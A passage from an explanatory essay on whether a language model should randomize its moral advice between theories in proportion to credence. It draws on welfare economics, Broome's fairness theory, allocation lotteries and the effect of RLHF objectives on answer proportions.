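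### One patient or ten thousand answers

Researchers disagree about when to use each formula. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) associates the ex post formula with cases where a single run matters most, and the ex ante formula with policies that run many times and accumulate rewards. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a patient whose treatment trades off a cure against side effects. The patient will have only one outcome, so they have little reason to care about the average over other patients.

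The user asking about the brother is in much the same position. But the scores in the table belong to moral theories, and each theory receives a score in every conversation. Over ten thousand separate draws at even odds, each theory's actual average would be very close to 5, so the minimum would also be about 5. If scores add up across conversations, the lottery then beats a month, which scores 4 under each theory, on actual results and not only on expected ones.

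*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, claiming that only the ex ante formula can properly guarantee fairness between objectives. But a developer could toss one coin and use the result for every answer until the next release. The ex ante formula would still give (5, 5), even though one theory would determine every answer. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) studies when generative AI tools should ask users for more information. It measures welfare over realised outcomes instead, with the sum, the product and the minimum as points on a scale of increasing aversion to inequality.

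The ex post formula can also conflict with both theories when they agree. With either the minimum or the product, it ranks the month above the even lottery, although both theories favour the lottery. This is awkward for a developer who adopts the formula to be fair to the theories.

### Diamond's coin

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 explains why both formulas have problems. Harsanyi was writing about people, but theories can take their place. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) presents the theorem using two main ideas. The first, Ex-Ante Pareto, requires that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it is better overall. The second, expected utility theory, values a gamble by averaging the utilities of its outcomes. One of its axioms, Independence, implies that a mixture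 of two equally good prospects is as good as either. If both the overall ranking and each person's ranking follow expected utility theory, and Ex-Ante Pareto holds, the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities.

The minimum and the product must therefore break one of these requirements. In their ex post form, they break Ex-Ante Pareto by choosing the month when both theories favour the lottery. In their ex ante form, they break Independence. For example, always reporting and never reporting each have a product of 0, but an even mixture of the two has a product of 25. The theorem doesn't show which requirement a developer should give up, and philosophers have defended both choices.

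The best-known argument against Independence is in Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). As Karni retells it in *Social welfare functions and fairness* (1996), two people have equal claims to a good that can't be divided. Giving it to either person is equally good, yet tossing a coin for it seems better than handing it to one of them, because the coin gives both a chance. Harsanyi's sum is linear in the probabilities, so it ranks the coin toss equal to giving the good to either person outright. The choice between the two verdicts about the brother has the same structure, since each verdict totals 10 and so does a lottery between them.

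Someone who wants to keep the sum can reply that fair procedures have good consequences. Military service is indivisible, for example, and Karni notes that a fair draft may improve recruits' morale and the army's performance. Such benefits of drawing lots can be included in the sum. This reply doesn't help when nobody's behaviour or feelings depend on how the decision was made.

Karni's own reply is to treat the procedure as part of the outcome. He imagines two people who each value a chance *p* of getting the good at √*p*. A fair coin is worth about 0.71 to each of them, for a total of 1.41, while giving the good to one person for certain totals 1. Society can still rank options by adding utilities, because each person's utility now includes the concern for fairness. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal instead put that concern in society's ranking, replacing Independence with weaker conditions that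 lead to a quadratic formula. Multiplying two theories' expected scores gives a simple formula of that kind.

Karni's reply is harder to apply to moral theories than to people. A person may care about having had a fair chance, but under utilitarianism the value of an act depends on its effect on welfare, and the chance that someone will follow utilitarianism has no extra value. Epstein and Segal's approach avoids this problem, but it assumes that theories are owed fair chances.

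### Why not draw again?

Suppose the developer adopts the ex ante product and the even draw lands on "report him". The scores are now certain to be (10, 0), so the product is 0. Switching to the month would raise the product to 16, and a fresh draw would raise it to 25. If that draw also gave "report him", the model would have the same reason to draw a third time, so it would never settle on an answer.

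In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern when people divided lottery tickets. In the paper's introductory example, household A holds ten red tickets that it did nothing to earn, and the participant divides ten blue ones between A and an equally deserving household B. One of the twenty tickets will win a prize. Most people give all the blue tickets to B, which makes the chances equal. When they learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to divide the blue tickets equally, although this raises A's overall chance of winning to 75%.

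For someone who judges the allocation only by each household's chance of winning, the second choice is inconsistent with the first. Andreoni and colleagues show that people who care only about consequences and strictly prefer mixed odds will generally be inconsistent in this way. But many participants may have been applying a rule such as "treat equal claims equally" to whatever tickets remained. Roughly 40% strictly preferred to commit in advance, and 30% preferred to stay free to revise. The people most likely to switch were disproportionately keen to stay flexible, so Andreoni and colleagues conclude that following a simple rule was the most common attitude.

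That explains the behaviour without showing that it is reasonable. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson defend a preference for fair chances and argue that it doesn't require tossing again. In their view, a chance can be valuable in itself, and half a chance can be worth more than half the good. If a coin assigns the good to one person and the decision-maker tosses again, the other person's overall chance becomes three-quarters, so the second toss removes the equal chances that justified the first. Someone who understands this can plan to toss once and keep to the result.

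Their reply means that what is best after the toss depends partly on what the decision-maker did before it. Critics object to giving the past this role. Gustafsson, discussing moral uncertainty, asks why a plan should have special authority merely because someone evaluated it earlier. He also objects that sticking to an old plan can mean ignoring new moral evidence, but this second objection doesn't apply here, because the result of a random draw isn't evidence about which theory is correct. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports Bradley and Stefánsson's general point that if an agent values a prospect in its own right, inconsistency over time doesn't prove that the agent is irrational.

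A developer who is sharing answers between theories has a simpler reason to keep the result, whether or not chances are valuable in themselves. If the model drew a second time whenever the first draw was "report him", it would give that advice in only a quarter of conversations. The theories' averages would become 2.5 and 7.5, and their product would fall from 25 to 18.75. Redrawing looks attractive only when the developer considers one conversation in isolation.

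### What the scores have to mean

The sum and the minimum both require the two theories' scores to be on a common scale. If we doubled the relationship-centred theory's scores, never reporting would have the highest sum, with 20 points against 12 for the month and 10 for always reporting. The odds that maximise the ex ante minimum would also change, from reporting half the time to reporting two-thirds of the time. Moral theories rarely include a way to convert one theory's scores into another's. Gustafsson gives the example of total and average utilitarianism. If one unit of average welfare counts the same as one unit of total welfare, average utilitarianism hardly affects most decisions, and any other conversion rate seems arbitrary.

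The product is less demanding, because doubling one theory's scores doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. However, the order can depend on where zero falls on each theory's scale. Adding 10 to every score changes the two verdicts to (20, 10) and (10, 20) and the month to (14, 14). The ex post product is then 200 for the lottery and 196 for the month, which reverses the earlier result of 0 against 16. A developer using the product must therefore say what a score of 0 stands for. In a bargain, 0 usually stands for what each side gets if the talks fail.

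None of this affects the original comparison, which set the lottery against the month separately under each theory. If the relationship-centred theory's scores are multiplied by 1,000, its average for the lottery is 5,000, still higher than its 4,000 for the month. But the comparison also requires that each theory value a gamble by its average score.

Using gambles to define the scores guarantees this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the method with fruit. If someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, the gamble is between a banana and a coconut, and the utility of a strawberry is the chance of a banana at which they would find the gamble exactly as good as the strawberry. On such a scale, a score of 4 for the month means that the duty-based theory ranks it level with a 40% chance of "report him" and a 60% chance of "don't report him". Averaging the scores is then legitimate, but someone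 must first work out what each theory implies about gambles, and many moral theories imply little about them.

Scores obtained in other ways may not support averaging. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to build reward models that add up different users' utilities, but acknowledges that its own utilities describe outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries. A reward model for each moral theory would have the same problem if its training data only compared one response with another. Its scores might rank the responses correctly without showing how the theory ranks a 50% chance of one of them.

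Risk aversion can reverse this result. Suppose both theories value each outcome at the square root of its score. The even lottery is then worth 1.58 to each theory (half the square root of 10), while a month scored at 4 is worth 2, so both rank the month higher. They would rank any compromise with a score above 2.5 over the lottery, even one well below the line on the graph.

Absolute prohibitions cause more trouble, because they conflict with Continuity, another axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose the relationship-centred theory ranks silence first, the month second and reporting last. Continuity implies that a gamble between silence and reporting must be better than the month if the chance of reporting is small enough. On a theory that absolutely forbids betraying a brother, the gamble may never be better, however small that chance. Giving betrayal a score of minus infinity doesn't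 represent such a theory well either, since a 1% chance of betrayal and a 99% chance would both average minus infinity, and the 1% chance is presumably better on that theory.

A more plausible version would first minimise the chance of betrayal and consider everything else afterwards, so it would favour the month over any lottery that might select "report him". But a prohibition can also count in favour of a lottery. If the duty-based theory absolutely forbids letting a fraud continue, the month is certain to break that rule, while an even lottery has only a 50% chance of breaking it. The two theories would then disagree about the lottery, and the developer couldn't resolve the disagreement by taking a sum, minimum or product of their scores, because neither theory supplies a score.

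## Whether fairness between moral theories is well defined

A developer who gives every moral theory a share of the answers needs a reason for doing so, and the most obvious one is fairness. The argument comes from work on how to allocate scarce goods among people. Adapted to moral theories, it has four premises:

1. Fairness requires a decision-maker to satisfy claims to a good in proportion to their strength.
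2. Some goods, such as a kidney or a one-word verdict, are indivisible, so nobody can share them out in proportion.
3. For an indivisible good, the next best thing is a chance of getting it that is proportional to the strength of the claim.
4. Moral theories have claims to influence over a model's answers, and a theory's credence is the strength of its claim.

If all four are true, the developer should draw between the theories with probabilities equal to their credences.

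### Broome's account of claims

The first three premises come from the philosopher John Broome, who was writing about people. In his account, a claim is a reason to give someone a good that the decision-maker owes them. Piller gives everyday examples in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Children have a claim to their parents' attention, and students to proper teaching. Someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but very few other people owe her an onion.

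Broome holds that claims should be satisfied, and that they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Fairness concerns only the proportion, so it is purely comparative. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, throwing it away is therefore perfectly fair. Tossing a coin is the next fairest option, because the patients get equal chances but only one gets the kidney. The doctor should still toss the coin, since saving a life matters more than the loss of fairness. Piller mentions children who can't agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win a draw. On Broome's theory, they are right that the draw would be less fair than no outing.

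Broome favours a weighted lottery when claims are unequal. If two equal claims call for equal chances, he thinks it implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance.

So if theories do have claims, a lottery between them in a single conversation is less fair than some alternatives. Suppose the two theories about the brother have equal credence. Giving him a month, which both theories scored at 4 in the earlier example, treats the theories equally, and so does refusing to answer, so both responses are perfectly fair. The lottery has a higher average score of 5, which is a reason to prefer it but not a reason of fairness. This disadvantage shrinks over thousands of conversations with separate draws, because each theory then gets about half of the answers.

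### Lotteries for kidneys and training places

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's account to algorithms that score people and give a scarce good to those with the highest scores. They derive two conditions from it, that people with stronger claims must have a greater chance and that everyone with a claim must have some chance. Their basic lottery picks one person at a time, giving each remaining person a chance proportional to their claim. If three people have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to one place, their chances are 45%, 30% and 25%. Always picking the top scorer violates both conditions, and a lottery with equal chances violates the first.

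Jain and colleagues base part of their case on scale. If many employers use the same software, they may all reject the same applicants, so the researchers measure the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down. In one set of simulations, randomizing only around the cut-off reduced this share by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers, and lowered expected utility by about 2%.

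They limit the draw in this way partly because of an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker. In their version, one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 1% chance. A weighted lottery would occasionally give the kidney to the second patient, which looks very unfair to the first. Their partial lottery gives some places outright to the people with the strongest claims, draws lots for the rest among those near the cut-off, and leaves out those with the weakest claims.

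Jain and colleagues also consider what to do when nobody knows how strong the claims are. Using Swiss data from 2003, they imagine an unemployment programme with places for a quarter of the people, meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. They train eleven models on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all eleven models rank in the top quarter gets a place, and the remaining places go by a lottery weighted by how many models put each person there. With one type of model, 32% of the places went by lottery. The share of places going to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

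Suppose there is only one place, and six models favour one applicant while five favour another. The applicants' chances would be 6/11 and 5/11, the same as if we picked one of the eleven models at random and followed it, as a lottery over theories does with theories. But Jain and colleagues randomize for the applicants' sake. They don't suggest that a model has a claim to be followed, or that ignoring it is unfair to it.

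### Who has the claim?

A moral theory has no interests, and nobody owes it anything. Whether utilitarianism is true doesn't depend on whether a language model ever gives the utilitarian answer. The fourth premise is therefore false on Broome's definition of a claim.

It is also a mistake to treat credence as the strength of a claim. Suppose two people each say that a bicycle is theirs, and the evidence makes it 60% likely that the first is telling the truth. Only one of them has a claim, and the 60% measures uncertainty about which one. A 60/40 draw would return the bicycle to its owner less often than giving it to the first person would. Rival moral theories are more like these two people than like two patients who both need a kidney, because at most one of them can be entirely right.

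The fairness argument could still work if the claims belonged to people, most naturally those who hold the theories. AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, takes roughly this approach. It treats AI alignment as the problem of choosing principles for AI systems by a fair procedure when people disagree about values and have claims of different strengths. It concludes that Broome's account requires some randomness in the systems themselves.

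People can be wronged, so this version avoids the main objection, but the probabilities would then depend on how many people hold each theory and how much those people have at stake. A popular theory with weak arguments could get a large share. The result would resemble distributional pluralism, and the developer would have to decide which population counts. It is also doubtful that people have a claim to have their views repeated to strangers. Taxpayers may well have a claim to influence how a system allocates public money, but it is hard to see why they would have a claim to influence private advice about somebody's brother.

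The user has a better claim to influence that advice. But good advice isn't scarce. A model can give its best answer to every user who asks, which serves them all equally well without a draw. If users have a claim to advice that reflects their own moral views, the probabilities should come from each user's credences. Even then, a user who leans strongly towards loyalty would probably rather hear what loyalty recommends than take a one-in-five chance of hearing the opposite.

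Finally, the claims might belong to the people affected by the decision. This fits Broome's account well when patients need a kidney, but a lottery over theories then gives them the wrong chances. Suppose one patient has a 51% chance of surviving the operation and the other a 49% chance, and every theory in the draw favours the patient with the better odds. That patient gets the kidney whichever theory the software draws, but a lottery weighted by the patients' own claims would give it to the other patient almost half the time.

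The brother isn't competing with anyone for a scarce good. If two men commit the same fraud and their siblings ask the same model for advice, separate draws may lead one sibling to report and the other not to. Jain and colleagues oppose randomizing outcomes in criminal justice because each defendant is entitled to a judgement on their own case, and the same worry applies here. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that people who lose in a random process deserve a reason to accept the result, which requires both equal chances in advance and a result that could easily have gone the other way. A man reported after a 60/40 draw could be told that it might easily have gone the other way, but this would be unconvincing after a 95/5 draw.

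The choice of claimant can change the probabilities a great deal. Suppose the developer has a credence of 0.6 in the duty-based theory, 30% of the public hold it while the rest hold the relationship-centred theory, and the user's own credence in it is 0.2:

| Who has the claim | What sets the probabilities | Chance of "report him" |
|---|---|---|
| The theories | The developer's credences | 60% |
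| People who hold the theories | A survey, if everyone has the same stake | 30% |
| The user | The user's credences | 20% |
| People in the brother's position | Equal treatment of similar cases | 0% or 100% |

Even in the first row, the developer must justify its credences. It could use its own staff's judgement or consult a panel of ethicists, but a panel's average depends on who sits on it. If six of ten members are certain of the duty-based theory and the other four are certain of its rival, the average credence in the duty-based theory is 0.6. Adding two more supporters of the rival lowers it to 0.5. The developer could defend its credences as the best available estimates of how likely each theory is to be true, but that would defend their accuracy without showing that the theories have been treated fairly.

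### Counting theories

*Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, an online post that proposes the simple lottery, lists as an advantage that "every theory gets an equal chance". But under its rule, a theory with a credence of 0.4 is twice as likely to be chosen as one with 0.2. The claim is true only in the sense that each point of credence adds the same amount to a theory's chance.

Giving every theory a literally equal chance would be worse, because the result would depend on how finely someone divided the theories. Suppose a developer lists utilitarianism and a duty-based theory, giving each a chance of one half. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, sometimes disagrees with average utilitarianism, so the developer might list them separately. The duty-based theory's chance would then fall to a third. With nine versions of utilitarianism, it would fall to a tenth, even though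 no one had offered a new argument against the duty-based theory. There is no official list to settle how many versions to count.

Credence shares avoid this problem only if whoever assigns the credences divides utilitarianism's original credence among its versions, so that their combined chance of being drawn stays the same. Someone who starts afresh with a list of nine kinds of utilitarianism and one duty-based theory might easily give the duty-based theory much less than half of their credence.

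### Getting the right answer and making a difference

Even if we agree on the credences, we still have to decide what to divide among the theories in proportion to them. The simplest measure of a theory's influence is how often the model gives the answer it supports, but this counts agreement between theories as influence. Suppose the duty-based theory has a credence of 0.4, the relationship-centred theory has 0.3, and contractualism, which judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, has the remaining 0.3. If contractualism also supports reporting the brother, the model gives that advice 70% of the time. This is far more often than the duty-based theory's credence suggests, because the model also gives that advice when the software draws contractualism.

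Another measure compares the lottery's results with and without the theory. Without the duty-based theory, contractualism and the relationship-centred theory would have equal chances, and the model would advise reporting half the time, so the duty-based theory adds 20 percentage points. If contractualism opposed reporting instead, the duty-based theory would raise the figure from 0% to 40%. On this measure, a theory has less influence when others agree with it, even though the lottery produces the answer it favours more often.

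Neither measure accounts for how much is at stake on each question according to each theory. Imagine 100 questions and two theories with equal credence. The relationship-centred theory has 10 points at stake on each of five questions about family, and only 0.1 points on each of the other 95. It could decide 50 of the 100 answers but none of the five about family. If a separate draw settles each question, the chance that it decides none of those five is 1 in 32.

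A developer could instead measure the share of its available points that each theory gets. In this example, the relationship-centred theory has 59.5 points at stake. If it wins 50 minor answers and none of the important ones, it gets 5 points, or about 8% of the total, despite winning half of the answers. This measure uses only the theory's own scale, so it doesn't require converting between theories, but it does require numerical scores, which some theories don't provide. The same lottery can therefore look fair on one measure and unfair on another. Broome's account doesn't settle which measure to use, because it isn't about theories.

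### Which theories enter the draw

The developer must also decide which theories to include. If the second of Jain and colleagues' conditions applied to theories, every theory with any credence would have some chance of being chosen, including one that permits cruelty to strangers. Hooker's objection is a reason to leave out the weakest theories, for instance those with a credence below 0.05.

But with a minimum credence, such as 0.05, it matters again how finely someone divides the theories. A theory with a credence of 0.08 is included, but if a critic persuades the developer that it is really two theories with 0.04 each, both are excluded. Two fringe theories could also be included if they were counted as one. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, argues that the thresholds used to turn algorithmic predictions into decisions are sometimes unfair, and that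 a lottery would be fairer. Vredenburgh mainly criticizes criteria that are both arbitrary and highly standardized. A cut-off of 0.05 applied to every conversation would be both, though Vredenburgh's argument concerns the claims of people, not theories.

Excluding particular answers would be safer. For example, the developer could rule out any answer condemned by theories with a combined credence above 0.95. Dividing or merging theories would leave the combined credence unchanged, and an unpopular theory could still be drawn for questions where its answer is acceptable. The developer would need to know which answers each theory condemns as well as which one it favours, but that is much less demanding than needing a full set of scores.

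### Giving every theory an equal say

Some philosophers have tried to define an equal say through the theories' scores. Variance normalization is the best-known method. It rescales each theory's scores so that they all have the same average and the same spread:

normalized score = (score − average score) / standard deviation

One way to normalize a theory's scores is to divide them by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. This supplies the common scale required for the sum and the minimum in the previous section. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 1,000 makes no difference, because its standard deviation rises by the same factor. The decision-maker then weights the normalized scores by credence and picks the option with the highest total. This usually gives one fixed answer, so it is an alternative to a lottery.

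In the case of the brother, suppose that there are only two options and that each theory scores the one it recommends at 10 and the other at 0. The normalized scores are 1 and −1 for both theories, so at equal credence the options tie. Now add a third option, selling the story to a newspaper. It scores 0 on the duty-based theory but −20 on the relationship-centred theory, which counts it as a terrible betrayal. The normalized gap between reporting and not reporting becomes 2.1 on the duty-based theory but only 0.8 on the relationship-centred one. "Report him" now wins at equal credence, even though nobody was going to sell the story. Not reporting him would win only if credence in the relationship-centred theory were above about 0.73.

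The developer could avoid the problem by normalizing once, over every question the model might receive. That would require listing those questions and deciding how much each should count, and those choices would be about as hard to justify as the credences.

Another problem arises over a series of decisions. Gustafsson extends his objection to My Favourite Theory to variance normalization, which can also recommend choices that together are worse under every theory than the opposite choices. This can happen when the developer normalizes each decision separately. Suppose there are three theories with equal credence and three decisions, each with two options. In each decision, two theories rate the first option 1 point higher and the remaining theory rates the second 10 points higher, with a different theory in the minority each time. Normalization makes these gaps equal, so the first option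 wins every time. Those choices score a total of 2 points under each theory, whereas choosing the second option every time would have scored 10.

A lottery over the theories does better here, giving each theory about 4.7 points on average, but that is still well below 10. For each theory to get all 10, the theories' delegates would have to trade votes, as they can in Newberry and Ord's parliament.

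The meaning of the common scale is also disputed. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against moral hedging*, denies that comparisons of moral value between theories are meaningful. If that is right, normalization can't show that neglecting a duty is as bad as betraying a sibling, and we can only treat them as equally important by convention. A defender could say that fairness justifies the convention, but theories aren't owed anything, so they aren't owed the equal say that this defense requires.

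### When no option comes out on top

Some other reasons to draw lots don't depend on fairness between theories. Nissan-Rozen (2011), in *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, describes a doctor with one kidney and three patients. Patient A seems to have a stronger claim than B because A is younger and more likely to survive the operation. B has a stronger claim than C for similar reasons. But C needs a kidney only because he donated one of his own to A a couple of months earlier, so C seems to have a stronger claim than A. Whichever patient the doctor chooses, another seems to deserve the kidney more.

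Nissan-Rozen thinks the doctor should be uncertain about these comparisons and should first reconsider them. If they still form a circle, he proposes that the doctor should at least never choose an option when another available option is more likely than not to be better. Choosing any one patient outright breaks this rule, but a lottery between the three can satisfy it. A later article, *Doing the best one can*, makes the same case for situations where a person can't assign exact moral values to the options without being arbitrary.

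The rule also determines the chances. For options A, B and C, let *q*(A, B) be the degree of belief that A is better than B. Then:

- A's chance is proportional to 2*q*(B, C) − 1
- B's chance is proportional to 2*q*(C, A) − 1
- C's chance is proportional to 2*q*(A, B) − 1

A's chance depends on how B compares with C because C is the only option that seems better than A. As the doctor becomes more confident that B is better than C, the case for C weakens and A looks better.

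The three theories in Newberry and Ord's voting example, which rank their options A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, produce the same kind of circle. Suppose the credences in them are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 instead of equal. The combined credence is then 0.65 that A is better than B, 0.75 that B is better than C, and 0.6 that C is better than A. Nissan-Rozen's lottery would choose A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. A lottery over the theories would choose them 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, so the two approaches can give different odds even when both recommend randomizing.

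Nissan-Rozen presents this as an account of when a lottery is right, without claiming that the lottery is fair. He thinks it avoids a problem with Broome's view. Over 10,000 pairs like the earlier patients, with survival chances of 51% and 49%, always choosing the patient with the better odds would save 5,100 people on average, while a lottery weighted by those odds would save about 5,002. Nissan-Rozen doubts that any gain in fairness could justify the lost lives. Jain and colleagues would reply that the loss may not be real when the estimates are uncertain, which is a good reply if an algorithm can't reliably tell 51% from 49%.

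His argument avoids the problem of who has the claim, but it justifies few lotteries. There can't be a circle with only two options. If the developer has a credence of 0.6 in the duty-based theory, "report him" is more likely than not to be the better answer, so under the rule the model should give it every time. The rule's result also doesn't depend on how much is at stake, only on how likely one option is to be better than another. The rule is therefore most useful for a language model when at least three answers are available and further thought hasn't broken the circle.

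### Keeping the machine out of moral judgement

Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher at a French nuclear research centre, defends randomness for a different reason. In *Randomness*, a conversation on the website of the telecoms company Orange, he discusses a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. He thinks that no rule for choosing the victim would be ethically flawless, and that good and bad should remain purely human concepts. If the car chooses at random, the harm still happens, but the car hasn't made a moral judgement.

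Grinbaum compares this to the biblical story of Joshua, who asks God which of his people has broken a divine ban. God refuses to name the culprit and tells him to draw lots. The draw points to Achan, who protests at first but confesses when Joshua tells him that lots will also divide the land among the tribes. Grinbaum takes the story to be about trust in the procedure. He also thinks it is enough for users to believe that chance decides, even if it doesn't.

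The other participant, Frédéric Serval, who manages a data analysis department at LEGO, points out that people always define the goals a machine pursues. This is also true of a lottery, since the developer chooses the theories and their probabilities. Grinbaum could accept this, because he wants moral judgement to stay with people. But he doubts that anyone can rank values by giving them numbers, and weighting a lottery by credence requires similar numbers. His argument fits an even draw between acceptable options better than a draw with odds of 60 to 40.

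In Real Life's *Just Randomness?*, the philosopher Michael Marder objects that randomness hides conflicts between worldviews without resolving them, and that justice requires people to give reasons for decisions. A language model could give reasons by explaining why the theory it drew by lot supports reporting the brother. But that explanation won't be why one user got this answer and another got the opposite one.

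It would also defeat Grinbaum's purpose, because a reply saying that the brother has no right to public money reads like a moral judgement in a way that a car's random swerve does not. To avoid this, the model would have to tell the user that it had picked the theory at random. Grinbaum's argument is therefore stronger for a system that must act, such as the car, than for a chatbot, which can describe both views and let the user decide.

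## What training does with divided moral preferences

A developer who wants a model to give two answers in set proportions needs a training method that produces those proportions. Most methods train the model on people's comparisons of responses. Suppose 70% of those people prefer "report him" to "don't report him", and the rest prefer the opposite. A few training objectives produce a model that gives the two answers in a 70/30 ratio, but the common ones produce a model that always or almost always gives the same answer.

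Sometimes the split disappears before training begins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey how training methods combine conflicting judgements. They note that many developers keep only the majority vote on each comparison and discard the rest as noise. If most people preferred "report him", the data then look as if everyone did.

### The pull of the reference model

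Suppose the split survives, and the reward model scores "report him" at 0.7 and "don't report him" at 0.3. A policy that gives the first answer with probability *p* earns an average reward of

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

This is highest when *p* is 1, so a model trained only to maximize reward gives the majority answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a 51/49 split has the same result. A fixed answer was optimal under the ex post formula for the same reason.

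In practice, developers subtract the penalty described earlier, which is β times the distance from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its reference probability, then averages over the replies that the new policy produces.

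*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to the other must leave the total unchanged. That requires the reward minus β × log(new probability / reference probability) to be the same for both answers, which rearranges to

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

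If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds in favor of "report him" are exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55 to 1, so the trained model gives that answer 98% of the time. This is the softmax formula with rewards in place of token scores and β in place of temperature, except that each answer is also weighted by its probability under the reference model. The table gives the resulting share of "report him" for three values of β and three reference models.

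| β | Reference gives it 20% | Reference gives it 50% | Reference gives it 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.47 | 37% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 98% | 99.5% |

The same 70/30 preference can therefore produce almost any split. A β of 0.47 gives 70% with an even-handed reference model, but it would turn a 90/10 preference, scored at 0.9 and 0.1, into 85/15. The reference model's own split is also a poor guide to what people want, since it depends mostly on the text the model learned from. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, object to the penalty in general because it leaves the model somewhere between one that imitates its training text and one that always gives the top-scoring answer, and neither has a good claim to represent people's preferences.

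Changing the distance measure doesn't solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues show that the bias remains for a family of divergences, even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, found that swapping the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler formula doesn't reliably make a model cover more answers in reinforcement learning, although many researchers had expected it to. The swap also changes the target distribution, which is why the expected effect isn't reliable.

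### Objectives that match the split

Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 keep the arithmetic simple, but most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that someone prefers the first of two answers is

exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

For a 70/30 split, the gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the minority answer would appear about once in 4,800 replies. With the same reference model and a β of 1, the policy would give the two answers in a 70/30 split, because its formula would match the one that describes the preferences.

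Xiao and colleagues base a training method on this coincidence. They remove the reference model and subtract the logarithm of the reply's probability from its reward, which adds a bonus for unlikely replies. They prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, only this bonus with a weight of exactly 1 reproduces the preferences in the reward model.

When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, it stopped writing readable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable each token is on average, rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. The method's bonus for variety rewarded gibberish, because nearly all possible token sequences are gibberish. They therefore restricted the bonus to replies that resemble natural language. The distance between the model's preferences and the reward model's, which would be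 0 for a perfect match, then fell from 1.16 under ordinary training to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B.

Even a perfect match would apply to individual replies rather than verdicts. Suppose "don't report him" has twice as many natural wordings as "report him", perhaps because people soften that advice in more ways, and every wording of a verdict gets the same reward. The totals would be in the ratio 0.7 to 0.6, and the model would advise reporting only 54% of the time. To match the verdicts, a developer would first have to group the wordings by verdict.

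*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with outcomes instead, and divides each outcome's reward by its current probability under the model. If the model says "don't report him" 10% of the time, that answer's reward of 0.3 counts as 3, while the 0.7 for reporting counts as 0.78. Training shifts towards the rarer answer until both scaled rewards equal 1, which happens at 70% for reporting and 30% against. Each training step has to treat the scaled rewards as fixed, because otherwise their exact average would be 0.7 + 0.3 whatever the split, and there would be nothing to maximize. Adding the reference penalty as well pulls the result back towards the reference model's split.

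### Lotteries only for cycles

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing rewards with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that returns probabilities. Despite its name, the rule divides probability among answers only in special cases, so it usually won't give a developer with a 70/30 split the lottery they are looking for.

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set can beat in a majority comparison. To compare two policies, one draws an answer from each and asks a random person which they prefer. Suppose a policy says "report him" with probability *q*, and its opponent always says "report him". When both say the same thing, each wins half the time, and "don't report him" beats "report him" 30% of the time. The policy therefore wins with probability

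0.5*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.2*q*

Only *q* = 1 raises this to one half, so the maximal lottery for a 70/30 split is to say "report him" every time. With any number of answers, if one beats each of the others by majority (a Condorcet winner), the maximal lottery is to give that answer every time.

Mixing begins when no single answer beats every other by majority. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, the same cycle as in Newberry and Ord's example. Any fixed answer loses to another by two to one, but a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against every opponent.

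Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this result. It skips the reward model and has the policy play against versions of itself, scoring each by how often people would prefer its replies. It aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this approximates a maximal lottery. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model here too, so the trained policy won't be an exact maximal lottery.

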